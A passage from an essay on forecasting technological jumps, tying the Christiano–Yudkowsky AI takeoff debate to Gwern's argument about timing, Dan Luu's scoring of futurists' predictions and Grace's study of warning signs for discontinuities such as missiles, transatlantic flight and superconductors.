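A more direct test would be to give successive models whole research projects and measure the value of what they produce without help. Under Christiano's view, that value should reach a tenth and then half of what a human team achieves, with enough time between stages for people to notice. Under Yudkowsky's, it could stay near zero until some missing component is added. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, if it is right, fits a stage that Christiano's view requires. Yudkowsky's view also permits such a stage, so whether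 the next doublings arrive in order or a system skips them would be much stronger evidence for one view over the other.

### Knowing what will happen but not when

In *Timing Technology*, Gwern argues that people often foresee what will become possible but rarely foresee when. His main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, where people were already imagining broadband and pocket computers. Gwern found their expectations remarkably accurate. But few of the people in the book became rich from the ideas, because they were usually several years too early or too late.

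People easily mistake a technology that is too early for a bad idea. AT&T showed a videophone at the New York World's Fair in 1964, and its failure became a standard example of engineers misunderstanding what people want, since people supposedly did not want to put on make-up before a call. Decades later, Gwern watched his aunt make a video call on her iPhone and concluded that the earlier machines had not been good enough.

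Virtual reality failed in this way several times. The idea dates from the 1950s, more than half a century before adequate screens and computers existed. Jaron Lanier, one of the field's pioneers, blamed the cost of sensors, displays and batteries, which no virtual-reality project could have lowered by itself. Researchers also had little reason to recommend waiting 20 years, because that would have meant giving up their own funding.

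After enough failures, people can miss the moment when an idea becomes feasible. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. Oculus did not start until 2012. (Luckey is hardly a neutral witness, because his account makes the opportunity look like one that only he noticed.)

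AI researchers misjudged their own obstacles in a similar way. In 1970 Donald Michie reported a poll in which most of them expected human-level AI within 10 to 100 years, and he wrote that they broadly agreed hardware was not the main problem. Gwern estimates that the computers of the time were at least a million times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap alone would take 30 years.

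Researchers sometimes deliberately build a technology before most people can afford it. In 1973 a team at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the Alto, a computer for one person, with a mouse and a screen that could show graphics. Each machine cost more than $10,000, too much for most offices or homes. But the team expected chips and memory to become cheap and wanted to learn beforehand what people could do with such a machine. The plan did not depend on the exact year, so expecting prices to fall was enough to justify it.

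Selling the idea did depend on the year. Xerox released a commercial successor to the Alto, the Star, in 1981 at about $16,000, and it sold poorly. Apple launched the Macintosh, which used many of the same ideas, at $2,495 in 1984. For technologies that are not yet practical, Gwern recommends building a prototype that proves the idea and shows which components are holding it back, and the Alto is a good example. He also suggests retrying failed ideas, less often after each failure but without ever giving up on them completely.

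### How good are futurists at predicting?

Gwern's examples are mostly ideas that eventually worked, which makes people look better at foreseeing what will happen than they are. The programmer Dan Luu took a less favourable sample, starting with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and grading those whose predictions were old enough to check.

| Predictor | Share of predictions correct | What the predictor relied on |
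|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Exponential progress in computers, biotechnology and quantum technology |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Exponential or faster growth in almost everything |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | 10% | Extending existing trends, with less exaggeration |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Detailed knowledge from working at Amazon and Google |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Betting against other people's unlikely claims |

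The futurist Alvin Toffler's predictions were usually too vague to score. Luu found that when Toffler was specific, he tended to declare a trend important just before it stopped.

People often repeat that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, but Luu graded the list of predictions cited for that figure and got 7%. One of Kurzweil's errors shows how extending a trend can go wrong. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and within ten years would be rising by more than a year every year, so that remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Life expectancy actually rose by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 he had moved his predicted date to 2029.

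Luu chose the last two people in the table from memory, rather than from Wikipedia's list of futurists, because he already knew they had decent records. He acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. The percentages also don't account for how hard each prediction was. Caplan, for example, mostly predicted that nothing unusual would happen. The table therefore cannot show how much expertise improves a forecast. Luu's explanation for the futurists' poor scores is more persuasive, because he points to what they overlooked. When Kurzweil was predicting ever faster growth in computing, for example, chip engineers already expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

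Luu also found that Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders predicted the future remarkably accurately, but their dates were too vague to score. That fits Gwern's claim, at least for people with deep knowledge of a field.

### Signs beforehand, and false alarms

The most useful sign of a coming jump was a fast-growing trend approaching a known requirement. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it gains enough speed early on. Grace calculates that the shortest crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin, and anyone who watched rockets improve could have predicted this. Cryptographers and the designers of Deep Blue also had estimates of how much computing they needed.

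Transatlantic flight had a similar threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 mph in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes took another 16 years to reach the necessary range of about 1,600 miles. They got faster in that time, and the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner.

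The same signs also appeared where no comparable breakthrough followed soon.

| Sign | Followed by a breakthrough | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A fast trend | Transatlantic flight, ballistic missiles | Infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, Kurzweil's life expectancy |
| Early versions that worked badly | Transatlantic telegraph, smartphones | Videophones in 1964, decades of virtual-reality headsets |
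| A major scientific discovery | Nuclear weapons, ceramic superconductors | Most other major discoveries of the 20th century |
| A surge of money or effort | Nuclear weapons, AlphaGo | Japan's state-funded research on virtual reality |

Nobody has systematically counted the false alarms. Both surveys started with technologies and looked for jumps, but a count would have to start with signs of a coming jump and record what followed. For fast trends, the closest thing to a count is Kurzweil's score, by which 93% of the predictions on that list failed. He mostly assumed that growth would continue or speed up, without calculating a requirement like the missile's 7,000 knots. For scientific discoveries, Grace looked at a list of about 70 from the 20th century that were comparable to nuclear fission and ceramic superconductors, and thought that far fewer than 70 had immediately given people a new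 ability.

The warning before a jump can also be very short. The first ceramic superconductor, discovered in 1986, worked at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, which was only modestly ahead of the trend and about the limit that the accepted theory allowed. The material that made the big jump followed the next year and worked at over 90 degrees.

A jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. AI Impacts found that the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before that jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Of the 20 trends with a discontinuity of some kind, six had none that coincided with such a change. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Fast progress after a jump can be brief. The Egyptians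 went from the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, to a pyramid of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.
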